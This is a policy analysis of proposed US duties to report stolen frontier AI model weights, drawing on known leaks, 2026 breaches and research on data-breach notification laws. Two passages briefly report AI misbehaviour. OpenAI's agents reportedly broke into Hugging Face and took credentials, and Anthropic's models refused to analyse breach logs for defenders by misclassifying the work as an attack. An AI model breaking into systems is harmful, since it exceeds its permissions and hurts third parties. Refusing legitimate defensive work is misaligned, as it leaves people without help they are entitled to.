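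AI companies and startups also pressed New York to copy SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Their lobbyists argued that uniform state laws would give companies certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). By this reasoning, later states would copy the first state's law, including any conditions that state had to accept to pass it.

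The White House has argued for a light national rule instead. According to DWT, a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a later policy framework calls for preempting state laws on AI development. As DWT describes them, neither is specifically about stolen weights. The administration's attitude shifted during 2026. Besides the voluntary reviews of new models, Bullock describes talk among senior officials of compulsory licensing before release, which would be much more burdensome than a duty to report a theft.

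Companies that preferred federal law disagreed about SB 53, a state bill. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI with the business groups that opposed the bill and wanted a national policy. Anthropic also preferred a federal law, but it supported the bill, arguing that AI's progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

A voluntary scheme, such as the House Science Committee's proposed database of AI flaws, would require even less of companies than a narrow duty to report. The Federation of American Scientists, which has proposed a national system for AI incident reports, says forms should "allow maximum information but require as little as possible", so that companies report without fear of leaks. To encourage reporting further, Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing the information only with developers that contribute their own, and giving commercially sensitive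 details of how a model was built only to governments.

The case for restraint in reporting stolen weights is strongest in the first few days after a developer suspects a theft. The people who can work out what a thief took are usually the same people who can shut the thief out, and drafting a report for a regulator takes them away from both tasks. Many suspicions will also turn out to be false alarms. A report that explains how someone reached the weights of a frontier model is valuable to other thieves, so a developer has reason to ask how well the agency guards its files.

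### Preventing the theft

In May 2024, the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, the best-known study of how to keep weights from being stolen. The study identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. It divides attackers into five levels of capability, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and defines five matching security levels. A developer can use these levels to judge which attackers its defences would probably stop.

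Nevo and colleagues recommended that a developer keep its weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can reach them, harden the software through which people use the model, and pay outsiders to try to break in. They thought that resisting the most capable states would take considerably more investment and several years. They did not argue against reporting, and their study, now more than two years old, predates the American reporting laws.

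California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards in place before training a frontier model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, more because of which models it covered than because of the security of weights. SB 53 instead lets large developers set their own security standards in the frameworks they publish.

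In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a firmer rule in a blueprint for federal legislation, which Khan (2026) reproduces with commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint calls on companies to "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". The proposal is a single sentence and doesn't specify how strong the protections should be or which attackers they should stop, both of which RAND's levels were meant to define.

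Limits on outgoing traffic can slow a theft that nobody has noticed and therefore nobody can report. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, copying the two-terabyte model described earlier would take about six months, which would give the developer more time to notice the theft.

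The formula for a reporting duty's effect can also be used to argue for putting security first. With the invented numbers used earlier, the duty made a difference in just under 5% of thefts. A security measure that stopped 5% of thefts would do as much, even if nobody detected the attempts. This comparison leaves out any thefts that the duty prevents by pushing developers to improve their security, so someone who expects that effect to be large could accept the arithmetic and still favour the duty.

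None of the organisations named here has proposed security rules as a substitute for reporting. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI asks for both security rules and reporting in its blueprint. Both companies agree with RAND that weights need strong protection before a theft, but that view does not settle how much a government should spend on receiving reports after one.

### What fits together

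OpenAI's blueprint is the clearest sign that the positions are compatible. OpenAI opposed SB 53 the year before, but it now wants federal law to require reports of "unauthorized access to sensitive model weights", with no mention of injury. It also wants companies to secure their weights, and would let them redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. OpenAI still wants one national law to override state rules on the same risks, so its view has changed more on what the law should contain than on who should write it.

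The wording leaves a gap. The reporting proposal refers to incidents "involving deployed models", while the security proposal covers unreleased weights. Read literally, the proposals would require a company to guard a model it had not yet released but might not require it to report the model's theft. OpenAI may not have intended this, and a drafter could fix it easily.

Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint and the discussion draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill agree most on incident reporting. She expects the difficulty to be in defining which incidents trigger a report. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later, she writes, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. She thinks the definition determines whether a reporting system captures real events or "collapses into noise or nothing".

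Moran's bill includes provisions meant to answer several industry objections, but it still requires companies to report thefts that have caused no harm. It directs the Commerce Department to minimise ambiguity, duplication and undue burden, and to consult developers when choosing which models to cover. A company that files a report keeps its trade-secret protection and legal privilege, as well as the use protection already described, and its first report may be incomplete. Arnold and Llerena could accept most of this, since they too favour confidentiality and a simple early notice. They would probably also welcome the department's power to subpoena records to check compliance, though a developer worried about exposure might like it much less.

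Security rules can be combined with any of these duties. Reports that identified which safeguard had failed would make the rules more effective, since other developers could then fix the same weakness. The positions are harder to combine when the same few engineers must contain an intrusion and explain it, or when officials want to warn other companies and the victim wants to keep the incident secret.

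### The five points in dispute

Five points of disagreement remain, and they partly depend on one another. For instance, if officials can do nothing useful about a stolen model, whether they learn of the theft in three days or fifteen makes little difference to the victims of its misuse.

1. Can a report still limit misuse after the weights have gone? Moran and his supporters think that a government with early information can respond before an incident becomes a larger threat. Those who put prevention first start from the fact that nobody can recall the copy. To settle the matter, one would need to know what the thief still requires in order to use the model, and whether anyone can deny it to him in time.

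2. Does a duty to report deter theft or diversion? Kolt and colleagues expected scrutiny to make careless developers more careful, while Hedger expected regulation to consume resources that companies could use better elsewhere. A thief may not care whether the victim has to file a form, but he may care if the victim has improved its security or if reports make stolen goods harder to pass on. The evidence has to come from laws about stolen personal data, guns, drugs and radioactive material.

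3. Would developers find thefts and report them? Arnold and Llerena think that companies might be reluctant to disclose serious events unless a law obliges them. The Federation of American Scientists worries that demanding too much will discourage them, because they fear leaks. Both concerns apply only to thefts that a developer has detected, and a developer that expects trouble from a discovery might look less hard.

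4. What event should trigger a report? LawAI's authors and the sponsors of the two federal bills would include a theft that has harmed nobody, while the three states wait for an injury. A broad trigger gives officials more false alarms to sort through, and a narrow one makes it more likely that they never hear of a theft they could have acted on.

5. Do short deadlines protect the developer or expose it? An early notice can bring help from investigators who have seen the same attacker before. It can also take staff away from the response, put half-established facts on record, and create another copy of sensitive information for someone to steal. Staged reporting and use protection are meant to reduce those costs, and the dispute is over whether they reduce them enough to justify a window of three days instead of fifteen.

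## Whether a report can limit the use of a copied model

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if its developer stores each weight in one byte, as many do when they run a model for customers. A thief can copy it in about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, or in about 9.3 days at ten megabits per second. Any transfer faster than about 31 megabits per second finishes within 72 hours, the general reporting window in New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act. The 72 hours start only when the developer notices something wrong, which may be months after the theft.

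A slow transfer leaves time to interrupt it. If a developer notices the ten-megabit copy at the end of the fourth day and cuts the connection, the thief has about 43% of the file. This is usually worth much less than 43% of the model, because the model produces an answer by applying many layers of weights in sequence, and a copy with layers missing will probably produce nonsense until somebody repairs it. But the developer's own engineers cut the connection, and they have no reason to wait for an official. If they waited three days for a reply, the thief would have about 76% of the file.

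Outsiders could help at this stage in one fairly narrow case. A thief may send the files to a rented server first and collect them later. If the developer can trace that server, the police or the company that owns it might freeze it before the thief returns. Somebody would have to alert them within hours, though, and a reporting deadline of three, seven or fifteen days doesn't ensure that.

Officials will usually learn of a theft after the thief already has a working copy. They can still reduce misuse, but only by denying the thief something else he needs. He needs chips to run the model and, depending on his plans, may also need paying customers, a website that will host the files, or targets that have not yet fixed the flaws the model can find.

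### Two leaks that nobody took back

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later the weights were on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that people could soon download the model through several torrents, which let users share files without a central server. According to Futurism, the source was most likely someone Meta had given early access. Meta did not deny the leak and said, according to Boughedda, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

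Meta and everyone else who followed the subject knew about the LLaMA leak within days. Meta asked websites to remove the files. Vice quotes a notice that called one user's copy on GitHub, a site for sharing code, "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", and found that copy offline. The torrents had no equivalent page to take down. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes around three hours to download on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. Users soon ran that version on a single Nvidia chip and a smaller one on a laptop.

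Three months later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). In July, Meta released LLaMA's successor for anyone to download, which left little reason to recall the first version.

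The second leak involved a model from Mistral, a French developer. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. Users found that it performed about as well as Mistral's best open model and argued over its origin. According to VentureBeat, some speculated that Mistral was secretly leaking its own model, since the company was known for releasing models without fanfare.

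Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces. He wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that each weight was stored with fewer digits to shrink the file. It was also watermarked, so Mistral may have been able to tell whose copy it was. Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral but did not demand the copy's removal, and the files stayed on Hugging Face.

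A confidential notice to a government office would have added almost nothing in the LLaMA and miqu leaks, because the office could have found the files on the same message board as everyone else. Once the files were public, the developers could remove individual copies but could not withdraw the model. Neither company had much reason to try harder, since LLaMA was a research model, miqu was an old one, and neither model gave users an ability that would alarm a security agency.

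The leaks provide much less evidence about covert theft, because a spy or a criminal gang would probably keep the weights private. A single holder with one copy is in principle easier to contain than thousands of strangers, but much harder to find.

### Confirmed cases since 2025

The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains no confirmed theft of a complete frontier model, though several well-publicised breaches could be mistaken for one. In March 2026 a misconfigured system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of a model called Claude Mythos, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The leak did not include the model's weights. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)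 reports no evidence that they tampered with public models.

The Fireworks breaches involved model weights, but only incomplete ones belonging to some of its customers. The company's first notice, on 9 October 2026, mentioned only stolen secrets, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, adds that Fireworks had at that point detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, it disclosed that intruders had reached both. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the incomplete models were accessed in the first breach. If that is right, Fireworks would probably have told officials that no models were affected if it had filed a report within 72 hours of discovering the breach on 6 October.

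The attackers in the first breach were a known criminal group that usually resold access to other people's models, so they may have had little interest in half-finished weights. Nobody has publicly traced any misuse to them.

### What others could do once they know

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns governments against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability" in its slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The table lists six responses that a report could trigger. Its speeds are rough estimates because nobody has yet tried these responses against a stolen frontier model.

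| Response | Who has the power | Likely speed | Against a criminal group | Against a state | Against an anonymous public upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and prosecute | FBI and Justice Department, with foreign police | Weeks to name a suspect, years to convict | Works if members are within reach | Mostly limited to its agents abroad | May catch the uploader but not the copies |
| Remove files from websites | The developer asks and the host decides | Hours to days | Only if the group publishes the files | No effect | Slows the spread |
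| Watch for large-scale hosting | Cloud companies, the developer, intelligence agencies | Weeks or longer | Works best if the group sells access | Little effect inside its own data centres | Finds businesses but not private users |
| Impose sanctions | Treasury and Commerce departments | Months | Weak unless members use banks or foreign suppliers | Can hurt companies that use the model | Nobody to name |
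| Warn other developers | The victim, industry bodies, security agencies | Hours to days, once someone decides to share | Protects the next target | Protects the next target | Protects the next target |
| Prepare defenders | The developer, security agencies, software makers | Days to warn, weeks or months to fix | Works | Works in part | Works |

The first four act against the thief or the copy, so they require finding one or the other, but the last two can go ahead even if nobody learns who has the weights.

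### Going after the thief or the copy

Investigators can be fairly quick to name a suspect. About a month after Fireworks discovered the first breach, its investigators had attributed it to a well-known group, according to Greig. UNN reported that nobody had identified the attackers in the second breach. Courts take much longer. The former Google engineer began copying files in 2022, prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and he was convicted in January 2026.

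An arrest could still prevent misuse if police reach the thief before he sells or shares the weights. They would have trouble knowing that they had succeeded because, unlike a stolen gun, the weights could also be on a drive they did not seize. Police can do little against an intelligence service except arrest its agents. Those may include the insider who made the copy, and arresting him would at least stop him from copying the next model.

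Asking websites to take down files is much faster. In May 2026 Hugging Face disabled a malicious upload that impersonated an OpenAI model. By then the page showed about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), though the uploaders may have inflated the count. Even if only one in a hundred was real, more than 2,000 people had the files before the site acted.

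A frontier model would spread more slowly than LLaMA did because it is much larger. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second, so a site that removed the files within 18 hours would cut off many ordinary users before they finished. Anyone with a gigabit connection would have finished long before and could start a torrent. Quick removal would therefore help more than it did with LLaMA, but it would only delay the spread. The developer can also request removal without telling any government, as Meta did. An official might help by persuading a reluctant or foreign site to comply.

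If the thief keeps the weights private, the remaining way to limit their use is to detect that he is running them. The developer's own records won't help, because they don't cover models run on someone else's system. Anthropic could detect that people had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development partly because the models ran on a system it oversaw, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

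Holding a one-terabyte model in memory takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each, which two ordinary AI servers can supply. A cloud company has thousands of customers renting that much for innocent reasons, so it would find a small group using one copy only by inspecting customers' files, which customers expect it not to do. Thieves who wanted to serve thousands of users would need far more chips, and they would have to advertise. According to Greig, Google's investigators already describe a growing illicit marketplace for hijacked access to models. Somebody watching that marketplace could buy access to a suspicious service and compare its answers with the original model's, but only if the developer had said that its model had been stolen. A state with its own data centres would not need to rent chips or sell access.

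The export controls on Anthropic's models blocked access because officials knew who was running the models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts. If a copy were stolen, officials would not know whom to send such an order to.

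Sanctions face the same obstacle, because the Treasury has to know whom to sanction. Once it does, it can freeze the target's assets and scare off its banks and suppliers. A US law in force since January 2023 calls for sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. A Chinese company with foreign customers would have something to lose if investigators tied its product to stolen weights, but an intelligence service that used the model only for its own operations would not. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report includes a set of recommendations for penalizing "illicit extraction", but the extraction it describes is mostly distillation, where the imitator usually sells a product and so has a business that penalties can hurt.

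### Warning the next target

A warning to other developers is most useful to those that share software or a cloud supplier with the victim, and it works as well against spies as against criminal gangs.

Some developers already have a channel for sharing this kind of information. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. "Threats" includes attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models. The forum's *Progress Update* lists possible attackers, their methods and technical signs of an intrusion as examples of what members may share. This is close to what other developers would want to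 know after a theft at one of them.

Members may also withhold such information, because the agreement is voluntary. The Forum's own assessment is that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Telling competitors about a jailbreak is much easier than telling them that one's own weights have been stolen or leaked.

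Two cases from 2026 suggest how long a company takes to tell another about a breach that affects it. OpenAI reportedly took ten days after the July attack to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*). Fireworks told Notion about the 24 October intrusion nine days after it happened. Neither case involved stolen frontier weights, and the companies may have spent part of the delay working out what had happened. Still, a 72-hour reporting duty would have given officials a first account about a week before the affected companies were told, assuming the reporting company understood enough to file one.

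The notice to Notion was useful even though it understated the breach. Fireworks at first believed that the breach had affected only synthetic test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Notion still cut its connection to Fireworks the next morning and deleted the files it kept there. Six days after the first notice, the companies confirmed that the attackers had taken real conversations. Deleting the files could not undo that theft, but it removed data the attackers might have taken later. After a theft of model weights, another AI developer that shared a supplier with the victim could take similar steps, even if the first notice was just as inaccurate.

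A government could spread such warnings beyond the Forum's six members. SpaceXAI, which received one of Ro Khanna's letters about weight theft, is not a member, and neither is Fireworks. In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies published a report warning of distillation by Chinese companies, according to Weld (2026). It came more than two months after the start of the campaign OpenAI had described, although the agencies may also have been drawing on other cases. A private alert to a dozen security teams could go out much faster, but an official would have to know whom to call and have the authority to send it.

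A legal duty to report could also discourage developers from sharing information voluntarily. The Forum, which takes no part in mandatory reporting, advises against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations. Suppose a developer asks the other members whether they have seen an odd pattern of logins. Under the FRONTIER Act, that question could later help show that the developer already had grounds for a reasonable belief that someone had accessed its weights, so its lawyers may advise it not to ask. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer protections for companies that share information. Moran's use protection covers the report a developer files with the government, not a message to a competitor.

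### Preparing for what the model can do

Because the developer still has the original model, it can study what the thief's copy can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can respond without anyone knowing who the thief is. It can run its own copy on widely used software and report the flaws it finds to the companies that maintain that software, in the hope that they release fixes before the thief finds the same flaws.

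Software makers may need weeks to write a fix, and some of their customers will install it months later or never. A well-funded state could also use the model against specialised systems that the developer had not thought to test. But each fix, once installed, stops everyone with a copy of the model from exploiting that flaw, including people who later get the copy from a torrent.

Defenders may need access to capable models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, Anthropic's models refused to examine the logs, apparently because they misclassified the work as an attack, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from China. After a theft, a government office could ask the developer to relax such restrictions for selected security teams. OpenAI gave more limited help after the July attack by publishing its preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened" (quoted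 in Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

Theft poses a particular problem for a developer holding back a model. According to the leaked drafts, Anthropic planned to give Claude Mythos first to a small group of customers who would evaluate its uses in cybersecurity, and then to widen access gradually. A slow release gives defenders a head start over attackers. If someone steals the weights before or during the release, defenders lose that head start but will keep working to the old timetable unless someone tells them.

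Preparation is harder for biological weapons because no company can send out a fix overnight, as it can for software. Officials could ask firms that make DNA to order to screen purchases more carefully, and public health agencies could look for particular signs of an outbreak. Both would take longer to arrange than a software fix, and the agencies would have to decide how much to reveal about what the model can do.

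Defenders will eventually have to do much of this work even if nobody steals anything, because downloadable models are catching up. CBS News reports that Moonshot says its open model Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A theft gives outsiders a given ability sooner, perhaps by months. A prompt report can, at most, let defenders do their own work earlier by some part of that time.

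## What data-breach notification laws show about deterrence

Requiring developers to report a stolen model may be worthwhile even when the report comes too late to limit that model's use, if the prospect of having to report prevents other thefts. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but American states have similar requirements for personal data. California's data-breach notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. A company that loses customers' personal information, such as Social Security numbers, must tell the people affected and, in some states, also a regulator.

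A breach-notification law could reduce crime in three ways. People who learn that a thief has their details can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit so nobody can open accounts in their name. Companies may spend more on security to avoid having to send notices. Thieves may earn less, because stolen card numbers lose their value once the owners cancel the cards. Researchers have measured companies' security and identity theft, which all three effects could reduce, but thieves' earnings are much harder to observe.

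### Identity theft after the laws

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%. A working version of the paper, which estimated the reduction at 5.7%, explains the method in detail. They used victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, grouped by half-year for all 50 states, giving 800 observations. Only California had a law before 2005. Eight states followed in 2005, nineteen in 2006 and seventeen by the end of 2009, leaving five without one.

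This uneven timing helps separate the effect of a law from national trends. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) illustrates this with Colorado and New Mexico. Colorado adopted its law in 2006, and its identity-theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people by 2007. In New Mexico, which had no law yet, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, its law prevented eight reports per 100,000 people. Romanosky and colleagues made this kind of comparison across all the states at once, controlling for lasting differences between states, national changes in each half-year, incomes, unemployment and other fraud.

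The comparison would be misleading if rising identity theft had led states to pass their laws, but Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted laws earlier or faster.

Romanosky and colleagues' estimate of how much the laws reduced identity theft is fairly fragile, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When they analysed the rate of identity theft instead of its logarithm, the reduction was 4.1% and the data were also consistent with no effect. Schneier writes in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version of the study, with data only to 2007, found a fall of about 2%. That result was not statistically significant, and the blog post *Please read more carefully* criticised a headline that treated it as proof that the laws had failed. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones, and the effect was clearest about a year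 after adoption. The researchers suggest that people may have grown used to the notices and begun to ignore them.

Romanosky and colleagues describe the 6.1% as a reduction in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the complaints they counted also include identity theft from stolen wallets and post. They say breaches caused up to 35% of identity thefts with a known source. If the laws reduced only that part, a 6.1% fall in the total would require breach-related identity theft to fall by at least 17%. That seems a large effect for letters that many people ignored. In one survey, 44% of identity-theft victims had disregarded a breach notice, and after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring used it. Better corporate security may account for some of the fall, or the estimate may include changes unrelated to the laws.

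Kesari studied a longer period, from 2000 to 2020, and estimated the effects of individual provisions. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights to match the adopting state's earlier record. The table lists each result beside the closest feature of a duty to report stolen model weights.

| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports | Closest feature of a weight-theft duty |
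|---|---|---|
| A state's first law, with notice to affected people | −5.6% | None, since nobody can list the people at risk |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% | Report to a state office or the Commerce Department |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% | Warning to cloud companies or other developers |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% | Reporting window, though most of these limits are 45, 60 or 90 days |
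| Duty also covers encrypted data | About −10% | Duty that covers theft of encrypted weights |
| Right of affected people to sue | About −3% to −5% | None |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | About +5% | Duty to report a theft that seems harmless |

Part of the increase in the last row may reflect more reporting rather than more theft, because people who receive more notices may check their accounts more often and report identity theft they would otherwise have missed. People who receive unnecessary notices may also learn to ignore important ones. An agency that employs people to read reports should be less likely to do that, though it could still receive too many.

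Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found a fall in identity theft from 2005 to 2010 but no significant change over the full period from 2005 to 2019. Their results agree with those of Romanosky and colleagues for the early years but conflict with Kesari's for the longer period. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Kesari warns that the standard regression Vaaler and Greenwood use can give biased results when states adopt laws at different times. His own method compares states that have a law with states that don't, and by the end of the period every state had one. The evidence best supports a modest early reduction in identity theft, but it is unclear whether that reduction lasted.

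### Whether companies became more secure

According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024), fear of losing customers is supposed to be the main reason companies respond to breach-notification laws. That fear may be exaggerated. In a memo on 43 companies, the think tank FDD (2020) found that measures of brand strength and familiarity rose by 13% to 22% after an average-sized breach. They fell, by 14% to 18%, only after the eleven largest breaches.

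The most direct evidence on security comes from how promptly companies updated the software that runs their websites. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, collected records for 213,810 American companies from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages along with technical details about the servers. The main estimate covers about 15,000 companies that used Apache, a free web-server program, before and after California's law. These companies were in trades with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, shops and clinics, so those outside California were unlikely to hold data on many Californians and could serve as a comparison.

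After the law, Californian companies ran software that was about ten days newer than it would otherwise have been. The software was 19 months old on average, so this was a 1.7% improvement, or up to 2.7% depending on how one treats sites that hid their version number. Companies with more than 250 employees improved by 6.6% to 7.9%. Murciano-Goroff found no significant effect among users of Microsoft's server software, but those servers revealed only major versions, so smaller updates would not have shown up.

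These improvements probably prevented very few break-ins. Among 172,613 companies that Murciano-Goroff followed from 2005 to 2018, older software was associated with a higher risk of being hacked. Murciano-Goroff's estimate implies that doubling the software's age raises the odds of a hack by about 12%. The paper interprets it as an 18.5% increase for each extra month, but the calculation used the logarithm of age. Even if old software caused all of the extra risk, making it 1.7% to 2.7% newer would lower the odds by less than half a percent. Companies may also have improved other defences, which data on web-server updates would not show.

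Financial studies also find that some companies responded to the laws. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that after the laws, companies became more likely to increase cybersecurity spending and investors demanded a lower return on the companies' shares, which suggests they saw less risk. The drop in required return was smaller for companies that had already acted against cyber risk. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* finds more spending only in states with stricter laws and at companies with a higher risk of a breach. According to *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, companies also held more cash, which helps them survive a breach but doesn't prevent one.

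The evidence on breaches themselves conflicts. Vaaler and Greenwood analysed 765 annual state totals (50 states and the District of Columbia over fifteen years) and found no significant change in the number of breaches or records exposed. By ordinary standards their estimates are not very precise, although they call them "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Their main estimate is that the number of breaches fell by about 4%, with a 95% interval from a fall of 24% to a rise of 21%. For records exposed, the interval runs from a fall of about 70% to more than a fourfold increase. The study could easily have missed a real reduction of 6%.

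Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, did find a significant reduction in breaches after the laws. They compared individual companies instead of state totals, and the reduction was larger at companies that relied more on sensitive customer data. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Both are plausible ways the laws could have reduced breaches.

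Both studies depend on breaches that somebody noticed and disclosed. A notification law brings to light incidents that companies would once have kept quiet, which is why Romanosky and colleagues avoided counting breaches. The added disclosures make breaches seem to increase after a law passes. They could therefore hide a real fall in Vaaler and Greenwood's data, and they make the fall that Kim, Wang and Wu found more convincing, unless companies responded to the laws by detecting or disclosing less. The laws probably led some companies to improve their security, but the improvements researchers have measured directly are small.

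### What carries over to weights

Reporting stolen model weights mostly does not protect victims the way a data-breach notice does. A shopper whose card number is stolen can cancel the card. A hospital attacked with a stolen model has nothing similar to cancel, and nobody could have known in advance to notify it. The nearest equivalent is to fix the software flaws that the model can find, which depends on officials and developers taking several steps after the report.

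Kesari's result for regulators looks more promising, because a weight-theft report would also go to an official body. But in his data, companies notified regulators in addition to individuals. State attorneys general and consumer agencies could investigate the company, recover money for customers or help people protect themselves, and Kesari cannot tell which of these mattered. His estimate is evidence for notifying a capable intermediary as well as the victims, but much weaker evidence for notifying an intermediary when there are no identifiable victims for it to help.

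The effect on thieves' earnings is also unlikely to apply to someone who steals a model for his own use, since reporting the theft does not disable his copy. Even for personal data, this effect is mostly inferred from what victims can do. Romanosky and colleagues note that the laws aim to change how potential victims protect themselves and do not act on criminals directly.

The effect on security investment could carry over to model weights even though the other two effects mostly do not, because it depends on how much a developer expects a theft to hurt it, not on whether anyone can help the victims afterwards. Frontier developers are large or well-funded, and larger companies responded more strongly to California's law. A theft of frontier weights would also resemble the eleven largest breaches in FDD's sample, which did hurt companies' brands, more than it would resemble an average breach.

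There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect. First, a developer already has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, whereas much of the harm from stolen customer records falls on the customers. A reporting duty therefore adds less to the developer's incentive. Second, breach laws make companies pay for letters, call centres and sometimes lawsuits, and they make the failure public. A confidential report to the Commerce Department involves almost none of this, and the use protection in Moran's bill would reduce the burden further. The developer would still have to answer officials' questions and worry that the news might leak. How much that increases its security spending probably depends on whether officials follow up.

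The reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois are likely to deter even less, because a developer does not have to report a theft until it has led to an injury. A security team would struggle to justify a larger budget by citing a report that the company would probably never have to file.

Companies also seem to respond to the details of a law. Murciano-Goroff cites research by Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states whose laws excused them from giving notice when the lost data was encrypted. Kesari found, however, that identity theft fell more in states that required notice even for encrypted data. Excusing developers from reporting stolen weights if the files were encrypted might therefore lead to more encryption without reducing harmful thefts, especially if the thief also took the key.

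The breach studies give some support to Kolt and colleagues, who expected scrutiny to make less cautious developers invest more in safety. They give less support to Hedger's concern that regulation would divert resources. Holding more cash leaves a company less to spend elsewhere, but these studies do not show that compliance took money away from security.

### Why nobody can repeat these studies for weights

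Murciano-Goroff recorded successful hacks at only 423 of 172,613 companies over fourteen years. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and observing ten of them for ten years would provide 100 company-years of data, compared with more than a million in Murciano-Goroff's analysis. No theft of a complete frontier model has been publicly confirmed.

Suppose a reporting duty reduced thefts of model weights by 6%, and researchers compared equally long periods with and without it. By a rough calculation, they would need about 4,200 thefts without the duty and 4,000 with it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the duty halved thefts, they would still need about 47 without it and 24 with it. Any country with that many thefts of frontier weights would change its policy long before the study was finished.

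A comparison group would also be hard to find. States adopted breach laws over fifteen years, so researchers could estimate the laws' effect by comparing states that had one with states that didn't. A federal reporting duty would cover all American frontier developers on the same day, leaving none to compare against. Developers in other countries would make poor comparisons because they face different spies and different security rules.

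Researchers would also lack an independent measure of the harm. Victims of identity theft complain to the Federal Trade Commission whether or not the company that lost their data discloses the breach. Misuse of a stolen model might not reveal where the model came from, so weight thefts would enter the statistics mainly through the reports the law required. A successful reporting requirement could therefore make thefts seem more common.

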